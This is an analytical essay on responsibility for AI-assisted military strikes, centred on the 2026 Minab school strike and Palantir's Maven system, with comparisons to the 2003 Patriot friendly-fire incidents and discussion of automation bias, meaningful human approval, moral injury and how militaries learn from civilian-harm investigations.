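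Under military procedure, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers should update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An agency with too much to watch can reasonably leave some records for others to check, as long as they know it is their job. In March, investigators still did not know how the outdated label had reached Centcom, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had held newer information all along.

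### From the database to the missile

In the last days of February, Pentagon officials were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Bloomberg's sources say that staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 streams of data, along with other possible targets. The site became one of the targets recommended for the first day, though it is unclear how much of that was due to Maven's ranking and how much to a person.

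In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such lists and working out how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in several minutes. They could have used the time saved to check old records. But the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which the officials say shortened the time available for settling on targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

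Centcom officers then used the Defense Intelligence Agency's data to produce the coordinates for the strike. They had a duty to check that data, and they had analysts they could ask, because the two intelligence agencies keep dozens, even hundreds, of them at commands like Centcom.

By a rough calculation, if an analyst took 15 minutes to look at a recent picture of each target, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. A 15-minute look would fall well short of full verification, and there were more candidates to check than targets hit. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says that planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to their lists in the weeks before the war. But a quick look can reveal a playground painted on asphalt, and the analysts could have started with the oldest records.

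No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, partly because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and partly because planners chose not to involve the teams. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. A review might not have caught the mistake, though the teams' work included mapping the civilians around a target.

Lawyers and operational commanders normally also review targets in the American system. A lawyer whose file describes a building as a Revolutionary Guard facility can apply every rule correctly and still clear an attack on a school. The lawyer or a commander could ask how old the description is, but both depend on the intelligence staff for the answer. Nobody has publicly named the officer who approved this target, or said how long that officer had to consider it.

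The launch crew relied on everyone earlier in the targeting process and had the least chance of knowing what was at the coordinates. According to YAC News, the UN mission concluded that the US had aimed the missiles at the school.

### Everyone relied on someone else

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each one's part can look too small, or too innocent, to deserve blame. In Minab's case, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Centcom could also each rely on the other. The agency could leave an old record alone because it expected Centcom to verify it, and Centcom could use the record because it came from the agency.

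A long chain of reviewers protects civilians only if the reviewers actually look. Suppose five people review a file, and each has an even chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they all look for themselves, the chance that everyone misses it is about 3%. If the last four trust the first, the chance is 50%. Both processes produce the same five signatures, and each signature may make the next person feel safer about not looking.

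Such failures can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance was basic to intelligence work and had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

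It is hard to argue that Minab falls into a responsibility gap, because the United States had known since the Belgrade bombing 27 years earlier that an out-of-date record could lead it to bomb the wrong building. Its own analyst had seen the changes, and a feasible check would very probably have revealed the school. People in the chain were responsible, even though the divided process hides this, but they were not all equally responsible. A launch crew had much less chance to act differently than whoever set the pace of targeting.

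Some of the responsibility also belongs to the Pentagon as a body. The three strangers at the collapsed building in Virginia Held's example had to create a way of deciding together, but Centcom and both intelligence agencies already belonged to one department, whose secretary could have ordered someone to connect the databases or check every old record before a war. Even if each official had a decent excuse, the department would still have to explain why it had arranged the work in a way that allowed everyone to have an excuse.

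### Human error, ignored warnings or too much trust in Maven

Officials and the supplier have given different accounts of what went wrong.

| Date (2026) | Who gave the account | What they said | Whom it mainly implicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Officials familiar with the early inquiry | Staff used outdated data without double-checking it, a common human error in war; new technology was unlikely to be the cause | Intelligence and targeting staff |
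| July | Three sources who spoke to CNN | Warnings to re-verify old intelligence appeared repeatedly, and senior officials ignored them for "expediency" | Senior officials |
| September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Old data, haste and staff cuts set the stage, and some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven | Those who planned the campaign, and some of Centcom's staff |
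| September | Palantir | It was not responsible for the data or for finding its deficiencies, and there was no evidence that its software was at fault | By implication, the government |

The accounts from March and September conflict less than they seem to, because relying too much on software is a human error, even when the software works properly. The March officials said that investigators had looked at whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published a week later, came to much the same verdict, that humans were at fault, but it also warned of people becoming too dependent on machine output. "Humans, not AI" is a sensible answer to the idea that a computer chose the school by itself, but it does less to explain why so many people failed to check, which the officials cited by Bloomberg were trying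 to do in September.

The July account is the most damaging to individuals, but it is unclear which software issued the warnings. The New Arab, summarising CNN, says they were part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which it does not name. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), also summarising CNN, calls them "database warnings". Either description could refer to Maven or to a separate system that supplied it with data.

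If the warnings came from Maven, the program flagged stale intelligence and people overrode it, which would be close to the opposite of automation bias. Investigators might be able to find out who decided to override each warning. If the warnings came from elsewhere, the staff who expected Maven to catch stale data took the lack of an alert to mean that the data was sound. This is the error of omission that Horowitz and Kahn describe, and it is harder to attribute to one person.

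There is some evidence for a separate system. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. This suggests that Maven had done little such checking before, but it may already have had a simpler alert for old records.

Both accounts could also be true, each of different people. Senior officials may have waived the warnings in one system because they wanted the list finished. Staff using another system may never have seen those warnings and assumed that Maven would have flagged any problem. In that case, no one who knew that the records were old was looking at the school's file.

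Erskine's idea of misplaced responsibility partly fits this case. Some Centcom staff relied on Maven to carry out a duty to check, though a program cannot hold duties. Erskine fears that people will mistake such programs for moral agents, but the staff need not have done so. They seem to have wrongly predicted what a device would do, like someone who expects a smoke alarm to go off when nobody has put a battery in it, though the officials could not say why they expected Maven to flag stale data. The staff needed to be told what Maven did not check, and reminding them that software has no conscience would have done little good.

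Palantir's statement makes one claim about the company's duties and another about its software's performance. The company said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts partly support this, saying that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. Palantir also said that there is no evidence that the software was at fault, but a program can meet its specification and still give its users a false idea of what it checks.

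The same two people said that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir was in a good position to notice this. Its staff include several former senior military officials, some of whom hold high-level security clearances and work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software working. No public evidence shows whether any of them knew that officers were counting on Maven to catch old intelligence. If any did and took no action, the company shares the blame whatever its contract says. If none did, Palantir's statement is fairer, although a supplier of targeting software arguably ought to find out what its users believe about it.

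The functions that Palantir added later have reportedly caught some anomalies, so software could do some of this checking. But that does not mean Palantir owed the Pentagon those functions before the war. The Pentagon was the customer and could have asked for them.

### The finding of the UN mission

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published a report (A/HRC/63/61) that covered the strike. The report found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN news service article in Global Issues. It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

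The mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. Bloomberg quotes it as saying that the US "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission's reason, which is that the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about whether it would strike one. Recklessness goes beyond negligence because the attacker knows of the danger and goes ahead, instead of failing to notice a danger he should have noticed.

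So the mission needs a person or institution to have been aware of the risk, and it names "the US". An institution's knowledge is hard to establish. In 2019 an analyst knew that the site had changed, and in 2026 planners knew they were about to attack it, but these facts together don't show that anyone knowingly risked hitting a school. If they did, a large organisation would count as aware of everything any employee had ever written down. For the institution to be aware, the knowledge should at least have reached people with the authority to act on it.

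According to CNN's sources, senior officials received repeated warnings that their intelligence was old, but pressed on to save time. If that is right, people with authority knew they might hit civilians somewhere on a list of 1,000 targets, even if they did not know about Minab. The mission's charge of recklessness would then be much stronger than if no one had noticed the outdated record.

The Reuters report also says the mission found that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. The American officials who described the inquiry spoke instead of an outdated record of a Guard facility. Both accounts could be right if a recent tip placed a commander in the compound and an old record led planners to treat the school as part of it. That would make the failure to check harder to excuse, because someone would have been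 thinking about this particular site shortly before the attack.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, according to Bloomberg. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission cannot bring criminal cases and that its report goes to the Human Rights Council for discussion. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. Yeni Şafak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called for full reparations to victims and for other countries to pursue accountability through universal jurisdiction, which lets a national court try certain grave crimes wherever they took place.

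### A report that stays unfinished

The Pentagon seems to have understood the basic mistake early. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how it had happened. In a July Associated Press article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Donald Trump nevertheless said in March that Iran was responsible for the strike, and in July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

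In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom, Fox News reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Later that week, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also put off an intelligence review tied to the strike.

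The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by October, Hegseth's advisers were telling some Pentagon staff that the report should wait until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though nobody had made a final decision on timing. In late November, the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, wrote that the reasons for the strike had still not been given. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

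The House Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for several months, but the Pentagon was still calling it ongoing. As long as it does so, it can argue that the 30 days have not begun. The Senate's draft would also compel release, and in October negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a common text.

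The military can finish an inquiry of this kind. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the Army's nearly 400-page report on that attack. The Army hasn't published that report either, and several relatives found it inadequate. But the Army briefed families on its contents in mid-November, and a general sat with one relative for about three hours.

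The US has not publicly accepted responsibility to the families in Minab. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik. In Congress, Massie read out articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reports that one of them accuses Hegseth of dismantling the safeguards for civilians. Hegseth's responsibility for the staff cuts is easier to establish than his responsibility for this strike, because no one can say whether the missing staff would have caught the mistake.

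While the report stays secret, Palantir can blame the government's data, and anonymous officials can blame colleagues who trusted Maven or superiors who were in a hurry. Each account may be accurate but incomplete, so no one has to lie to avoid responsibility.

### What AI contributed

People, not AI, turned the school into a military target by failing to update the entry for a military site that had been in American records for years. AI's part in selecting it for attack is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Their account covers the campaign as a whole and doesn't show whether Maven ranked the Minab site highly or merely displayed it. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role in the strike, Hegseth's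 office referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment.

Much of the early speculation was about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which runs inside Maven. Defense One (2026) cautions that this misunderstands Claude's role, since Claude is only one part of the system. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. No public evidence links Claude to the file on the school.

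The case that Maven contributed through speed is better. Staff who can draw up a target list in minutes can meet a plan's demand for 1,000 targets in a day, and nobody may ever have to say that there is no time to check them all. But the administration wanted an assault on that scale, and without Maven it might have demanded the same number from exhausted staff, with similar results. Or it might have accepted a shorter list, which could well have still included a naval base in Minab, since the Guard's navy was a priority.

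Some people probably also took false reassurance from Maven. The officials who described this had direct knowledge of the inquiry, and their account is consistent with experiments on people who rely on decision aids. But the officials are anonymous and the colleagues they described are unnamed, and their account doesn't establish that those colleagues would have looked at a recent picture if they had never used Maven. The planners of the Belgrade strike had no such program and didn't check either.

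Records could resolve most of this. A log of the warnings would show which system issued them, whether any concerned the Minab site, and who dismissed them. The site's history in Maven would show who added it, when it became a recommended target, and whether anyone opened a recent satellite image before approving the strike. Military software commonly keeps such records, and investigators who have interviewed the people involved have probably seen them.

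## How an approval step shifts blame to the last person in the chain

If the Pentagon ever releases its records on Minab, the easiest name to find will probably be the name of the person who approved the strike. A log records who approved a target and when, but there may be no record that someone failed to connect two databases. This makes the approver convenient to blame, even if nearly everyone above her had more control over what happened.

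### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame when automated systems they had little control over fail, while the technology keeps its good reputation. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off, and pilots who were more used to monitoring an Airbus than flying one by hand had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. News reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on Airbus, which knew the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, though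 not yet on this plane.

Elish also notes that under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the machine is not at fault under those rules, so only the pilot can be. Elish thinks this makes the pilot a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat, because he can be blamed even if nobody sets out to blame him.

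Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced the fault to its software. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish expects a crumple zone to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. An officer-approved strike on a school meets both conditions.

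An approval step can create both Mary Cummings's moral buffer, in which the operator feels less responsible, and a moral crumple zone, in which others blame the operator. An analyst may click through forty files feeling that the program has already decided and that her clicks are too minor to be choices. She may then learn at a hearing that the army regards all forty decisions as hers, with the record of her clicks as evidence.

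Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, mostly American. It shows that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. She also says she is studying public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are a useful test of her idea in war because several official bodies investigated them.

### Two aircraft in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that the battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent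 an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The soldiers fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but either way the crew had little time to ask for help. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second type of electronic query. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's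 path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but they had a strong reason not to wait because they thought a missile was seconds away.

John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who wrote the laboratory's report, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

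On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

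Commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but it led the tactical director to make the decision to fire without realising it.

Investigators' findings about the soldiers were fairly mild. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). No one faced charges or discipline. The F/A-18 inquiry was harsher. It found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the public summary gave no details. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias.

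Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), so the recommendation apparently came to nothing. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

There were many more findings about the institutions:

- **Settings.** The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world. The Ministry of Defence summary says that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also says that the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft.
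- **Doctrine.** The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, mistaking one in 20,000 for a missile would be enough to cause two such accidents.
- **Known faults.** The electronic query system had already performed poorly in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but Hawley reports that the warnings never made it into operators' training.
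- **Training.** An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had withered. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

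Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in 1992. Michael Vane, the general who commissioned his later study, worried about operators' "lack of vigilance", and the project became known as Patriot Vigilance. But Hawley traced the operators' mistakes to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and cautioned against blaming the operators too much.

The Patriot cases therefore support only part of Elish's argument. The soldiers had responsibility without much control, as she would predict, but officials mostly declined to blame them, apart from the recommended reprimand, and didn't publicly blame anyone else. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado (Caplin, 2004). That is a fair account of the causes, but people chose the classification criteria and cut the training, and sparing the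 crew did nothing to identify those people. The classified versions of the inquiries may have named them.

### "Humans make decisions"

In spring 2026, Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions, CNN's Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. This may well be true, but it would also have been true of the tactical director who gave the order about the launchers. To know whether a human controlled a strike, we need to know what that person was in a position to decide.

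Witnesses made this point at a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI speeds up targeting, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. The witnesses gave expert opinion and did not measure how often this happens, but the Patriot inquiries describe the same problem in detail.

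Mysyshyn's list is a good start. The Patriot cases suggest adding competence to it, and the accounts from Gaza of superiors shouting for more targets suggest adding freedom from pressure. An approval is a real decision if the person giving it has:

1. **Relevant information.** She can see evidence that might show the recommendation to be wrong. A score is no help with this, because it is just the recommendation expressed as a number.
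2. **Time.** She has long enough to examine that evidence and follow up anything odd.
3. **Competence.** She knows how the system works and how it tends to fail. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.
4. **Authority to refuse.** If she says no, the attack stops, instead of going to a colleague who will say yes.
5. **No penalty for refusing.** Small penalties count too, such as having to explain every rejection in writing when approvals need no explanation.

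The time a person needs to decide depends on the evidence. The Lantos Commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004. Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he could see the evidence he needed and had the authority to act on it.

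The last condition is sometimes impossible to meet. A Patriot crew that wrongly refuses to fire may die, and changing office procedure won't remove that risk. When the danger is this immediate, people have to do most of the deciding earlier, when they choose the software's criteria and the rules of engagement.

### Two reviewers

Suppose that two lieutenants, Reyes and Cole, review targets in different armies. Both armies can truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

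| | Reyes | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A location and a score of 91 out of 100 | The score, this week's satellite images, the phone records and the date of each record |
| Time | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Competence | A day's training on how to use the screen | A course that includes the program's past mistakes |
| Authority to refuse | A rejected file goes to another reviewer | A rejection stops the strike unless new evidence comes in |
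| Penalty for refusing | A written explanation each time, and a supervisor who counts approvals | None |

Two people each approve a strike on a house, and each strike kills a family. Both logs show a name, a time and a click.

If Cole never opened the satellite images and they showed children's bicycles in the yard, he is seriously to blame. If he studied everything and nothing suggested that a family lived there, the fault lies with someone else, or possibly with no one. Reyes had nothing to study, so most of the blame belongs to the people who designed her job. She might still deserve some blame for going along with the arrangement without complaint, depending on what she would have risked by complaining.

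Giving her more time or more evidence, but not both, might not help. If she had 20 minutes but only the score, she would just look at the number for longer, and she couldn't read all of Cole's evidence in 20 seconds.

In an eight-hour day, Reyes can review 1,440 files and Cole only 24. But an army can usually make up the difference by adding reviewers or accepting a short delay, as it probably could have in Gaza and Iran. An army that gives its reviewers 20 seconds per file has usually chosen that limit, and having Reyes click a button doesn't make her responsible for the choice.

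### The case for a named decision-maker

A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. A good military argument supports naming a particular person in advance. If designers, trainers, analysts and ministers all share responsibility, each can point to the others, as people did after Minab. An officer who knows she will have to answer for a strike also has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand.

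Nor does command require full control, since commanders share responsibility for soldiers who make choices of their own, as Schieman argues.

The argument works when the named person has power over the conditions of the decision. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, but they also give the pilot final authority over how to operate it. A senior commander who can demand newer images, bring in more reviewers or cut the target list has similar authority, so it is fair to hold that commander responsible for how the whole process works. Reyes can't do any of these things, so putting her name on a strike satisfies the demand for a named person without giving anyone a reason to fix the process.

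Naming someone also has to lead to further investigation. The Pentagon official's phrase covers both the operator and the chain of command, which is right if investigators examine both.

### Moral injury

Operators may also blame themselves. Psychologists use "moral injury" for the lasting harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues that people may become "morally enmeshed" with the machines they work with and feel responsible for what the machines do. Other writers expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers moral injury by doing the killing for them.

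Alexander draws on reports that bomb-disposal troops in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, grieved when they were destroyed and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. He also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel terrible, and would think something was wrong with him if he didn't, even though it would be unfair to blame him. Alexander thinks that someone whose autonomous weapon kills civilians could feel much the same.

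This is mainly a theoretical argument, and Alexander says the only existing data come from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These findings suggest that distance alone doesn't protect people. But drone crews choose their targets and watch them die, so the studies can't show how people feel about a choice that software made for them. The diagnoses also include depression and anxiety, which can have many causes besides moral injury.

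If Alexander is right, a moral buffer may not last. An operator could at first feel that the machine had decided, and later feel that she had killed someone. An inquiry should be careful not to treat her feeling of guilt as an admission of fault, since Williams's driver would feel guilty too, even though he was not at fault.

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term "moral injury", defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. Superiors who gave Reyes 20 seconds and a score, and then blamed her for the deaths, would betray her in this sense.

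## How a military loses the capacity to learn from its mistakes

If an army blames Reyes for a strike and then gives her successor the same 20 seconds and the same kind of score, it will probably kill another family for the same reason. Erskine counts states as moral agents partly because they can learn from their mistakes, and she thinks AI could weaken that capacity. After 2022, the Pentagon built up a staff to learn from strikes on civilians, but it has since cut most of that staff for reasons that had little to do with AI.

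### How a state learns

Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, set out the worry in an article about how governments decide whether to go to war. They divide institutional learning into two parts. First, the organisation formally reviews its past conduct and commits to a change. Then it alters its rules or structure so that it will behave differently even if everyone who works there still thinks the same way. Erskine and Davis don't count machine learning, because they think a program that adjusts its parameters has not reflected on anything.

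Erskine and Davis use Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war as an example of both parts of learning, recognising mistakes and responding to them. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced the inquiry in 2009, and its chairman, John Chilcot, reported seven years later. He concluded that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how officials passed on advice and how ministers made decisions about national security. The findings came 13 years after the invasion, and Erskine and Davis don't claim that this response will prevent another such war.

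Erskine and Davis think a state needs this capacity to respond to other states' judgements. When other governments condemned the invasion, Britain could compare its conduct with the rules they appealed to, and then either reform or defend what it had done. Erskine and Davis hold that a state cannot accept such rules as its own unless it can learn, though being able to learn doesn't guarantee that it will accept them. This is plausible, but a state can show restraint without learning. A government may call off a war because it fears sanctions, or voters may replace it with one that opposes the war. Such restraint is probably less reliable, since it lasts only as long as the pressure does.

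### Four ways AI could interfere

Erskine and Davis are not imagining a machine that advises the president. They expect governments to use AI at many levels, to forecast attacks, interpret an enemy's movements and predict what a war would cost, with each output feeding into the next report up the chain. They call this "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine species in *Star Trek*. People would still make the final decision, but Erskine and Davis expect four things to go wrong:

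- **Disruption.** New systems would reroute information and break existing chains of command, along with the reviews that go with them, at least for a while.
- **Obscurity.** Reviewers would find that a prediction had carried great weight, but could not work out how the model had reached it.
- **Institutional automation bias.** The state would shorten or abolish checks on the output, so that deferring to software became official procedure as well as a habit of individuals.
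- **Conservatism.** Models trained on the past would steer governments towards what states have done before, and an option without a precedent might never come up.

A state in this condition could not find out why it had made a bad decision, so it could not correct the cause, and criticism from other states would affect it less. Erskine and Davis call this "institutional atrophy". If it happened to many states, the shared rules about when war is permissible could decay too.

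Most of this is a forecast, and Erskine and Davis describe their argument as an initial provocation for others to test. They have evidence that such tools exist, but their examples don't show a government learning less because it used AI. Between 2019 and 2021, an American special forces unit in Afghanistan worked on a model called Raven Sentry, which reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70% accuracy. Rhombus Power, a security consultancy, says its own models predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead.

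The evidence for the four effects also varies in strength. Obscurity has the best support, because even developers often struggle to explain a particular output. Experiments have found automation bias in individuals, but nobody has measured it in a state. The nearest thing to an example comes from targeting, where the Israeli officers say their army reduced the identity check on Lavender's junior targets to listening for a man's voice. Erskine and Davis base their case for disruption largely on Rhombus Power's own call for governments to reorganise around data. Conservatism is an inference from how developers train models, and it seems the weakest of the four, because officials also reason from past wars and often do it badly.

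Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq War began six years after the invasion, but he could still read old memos and question the ministers who wrote them. If an opaque model's forecast had tipped the decision to invade, he would have needed the model itself, and by then the government would probably have replaced it several times.

### What an investigator needs after a strike

It can be hard to establish why a single air strike caused harm. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* explains that investigators try to determine whether the cause was malice, a technical fault or something systemic, and that critics often accuse states of settling too readily on an accident. AI can make this harder when people can see only a system's inputs and outputs. It can also help, because digital systems can record what people forget or would prefer to forget.

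Suppose the ministry in the invented example investigates the strike on the house with the generator six months later. Its investigators would need several things:

1. **A log with times.** This would show who opened the file, for how long and what they clicked. The analyst had five minutes, but she may have used one.
2. **The version of the program, with its settings.** The supplier may have updated it since. If the new version ranks the house near the bottom, an investigator who runs it could wrongly conclude that the analyst ignored the program.
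3. **The data that the analyst saw.** If someone has since added a map of the power cuts, the file will look far more suspicious than it did on the night, and she will look careless.
4. **The reasons for approval, written at the time.** A click shows only that the commander approved. A note saying "dozens of phones every evening, consistent with a command post" would show that he had not considered any other explanation.
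5. **An investigator who can read all this.** That person needs technical help, access to the supplier's test results and some independence from whoever set the five-minute limit.

Keeping such records doesn't take much time. A one-sentence reason takes perhaps 30 seconds to write, so a commander with forty files would spend 20 minutes on them. Officers in a hurry might paste the same sentence into every file, but an investigator would learn something from the repetition too.

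An American strike in Syria shows how much can depend on a missing record. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and the American news site The Intercept, reports that Project Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Three farm workers were in the vehicle, on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

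The AI's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The detection may have been accurate, since there was a vehicle, but the important questions were who was in it and where it was going. A record of what the commander saw and heard could show whether the alert made him more willing to fire, but journalists who investigated the strike in 2019 had no reason to ask about one.

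Even complete records of one strike show only what went wrong in that strike. To learn that the program misclassifies generators as command posts, the ministry would have to compare many strikes and know how many civilians each one killed, so it needs people whose job is to find this out.

### Kabul and the 2022 plan

The US military took on staff to help it learn from its mistakes after a strike that embarrassed it. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a Toyota in Kabul. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport three days earlier, and the people tracking the car believed it held another bomb. They had watched it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading containers of water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven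 children. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, initially called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake in September, after reporters retraced Ahmadi's day.

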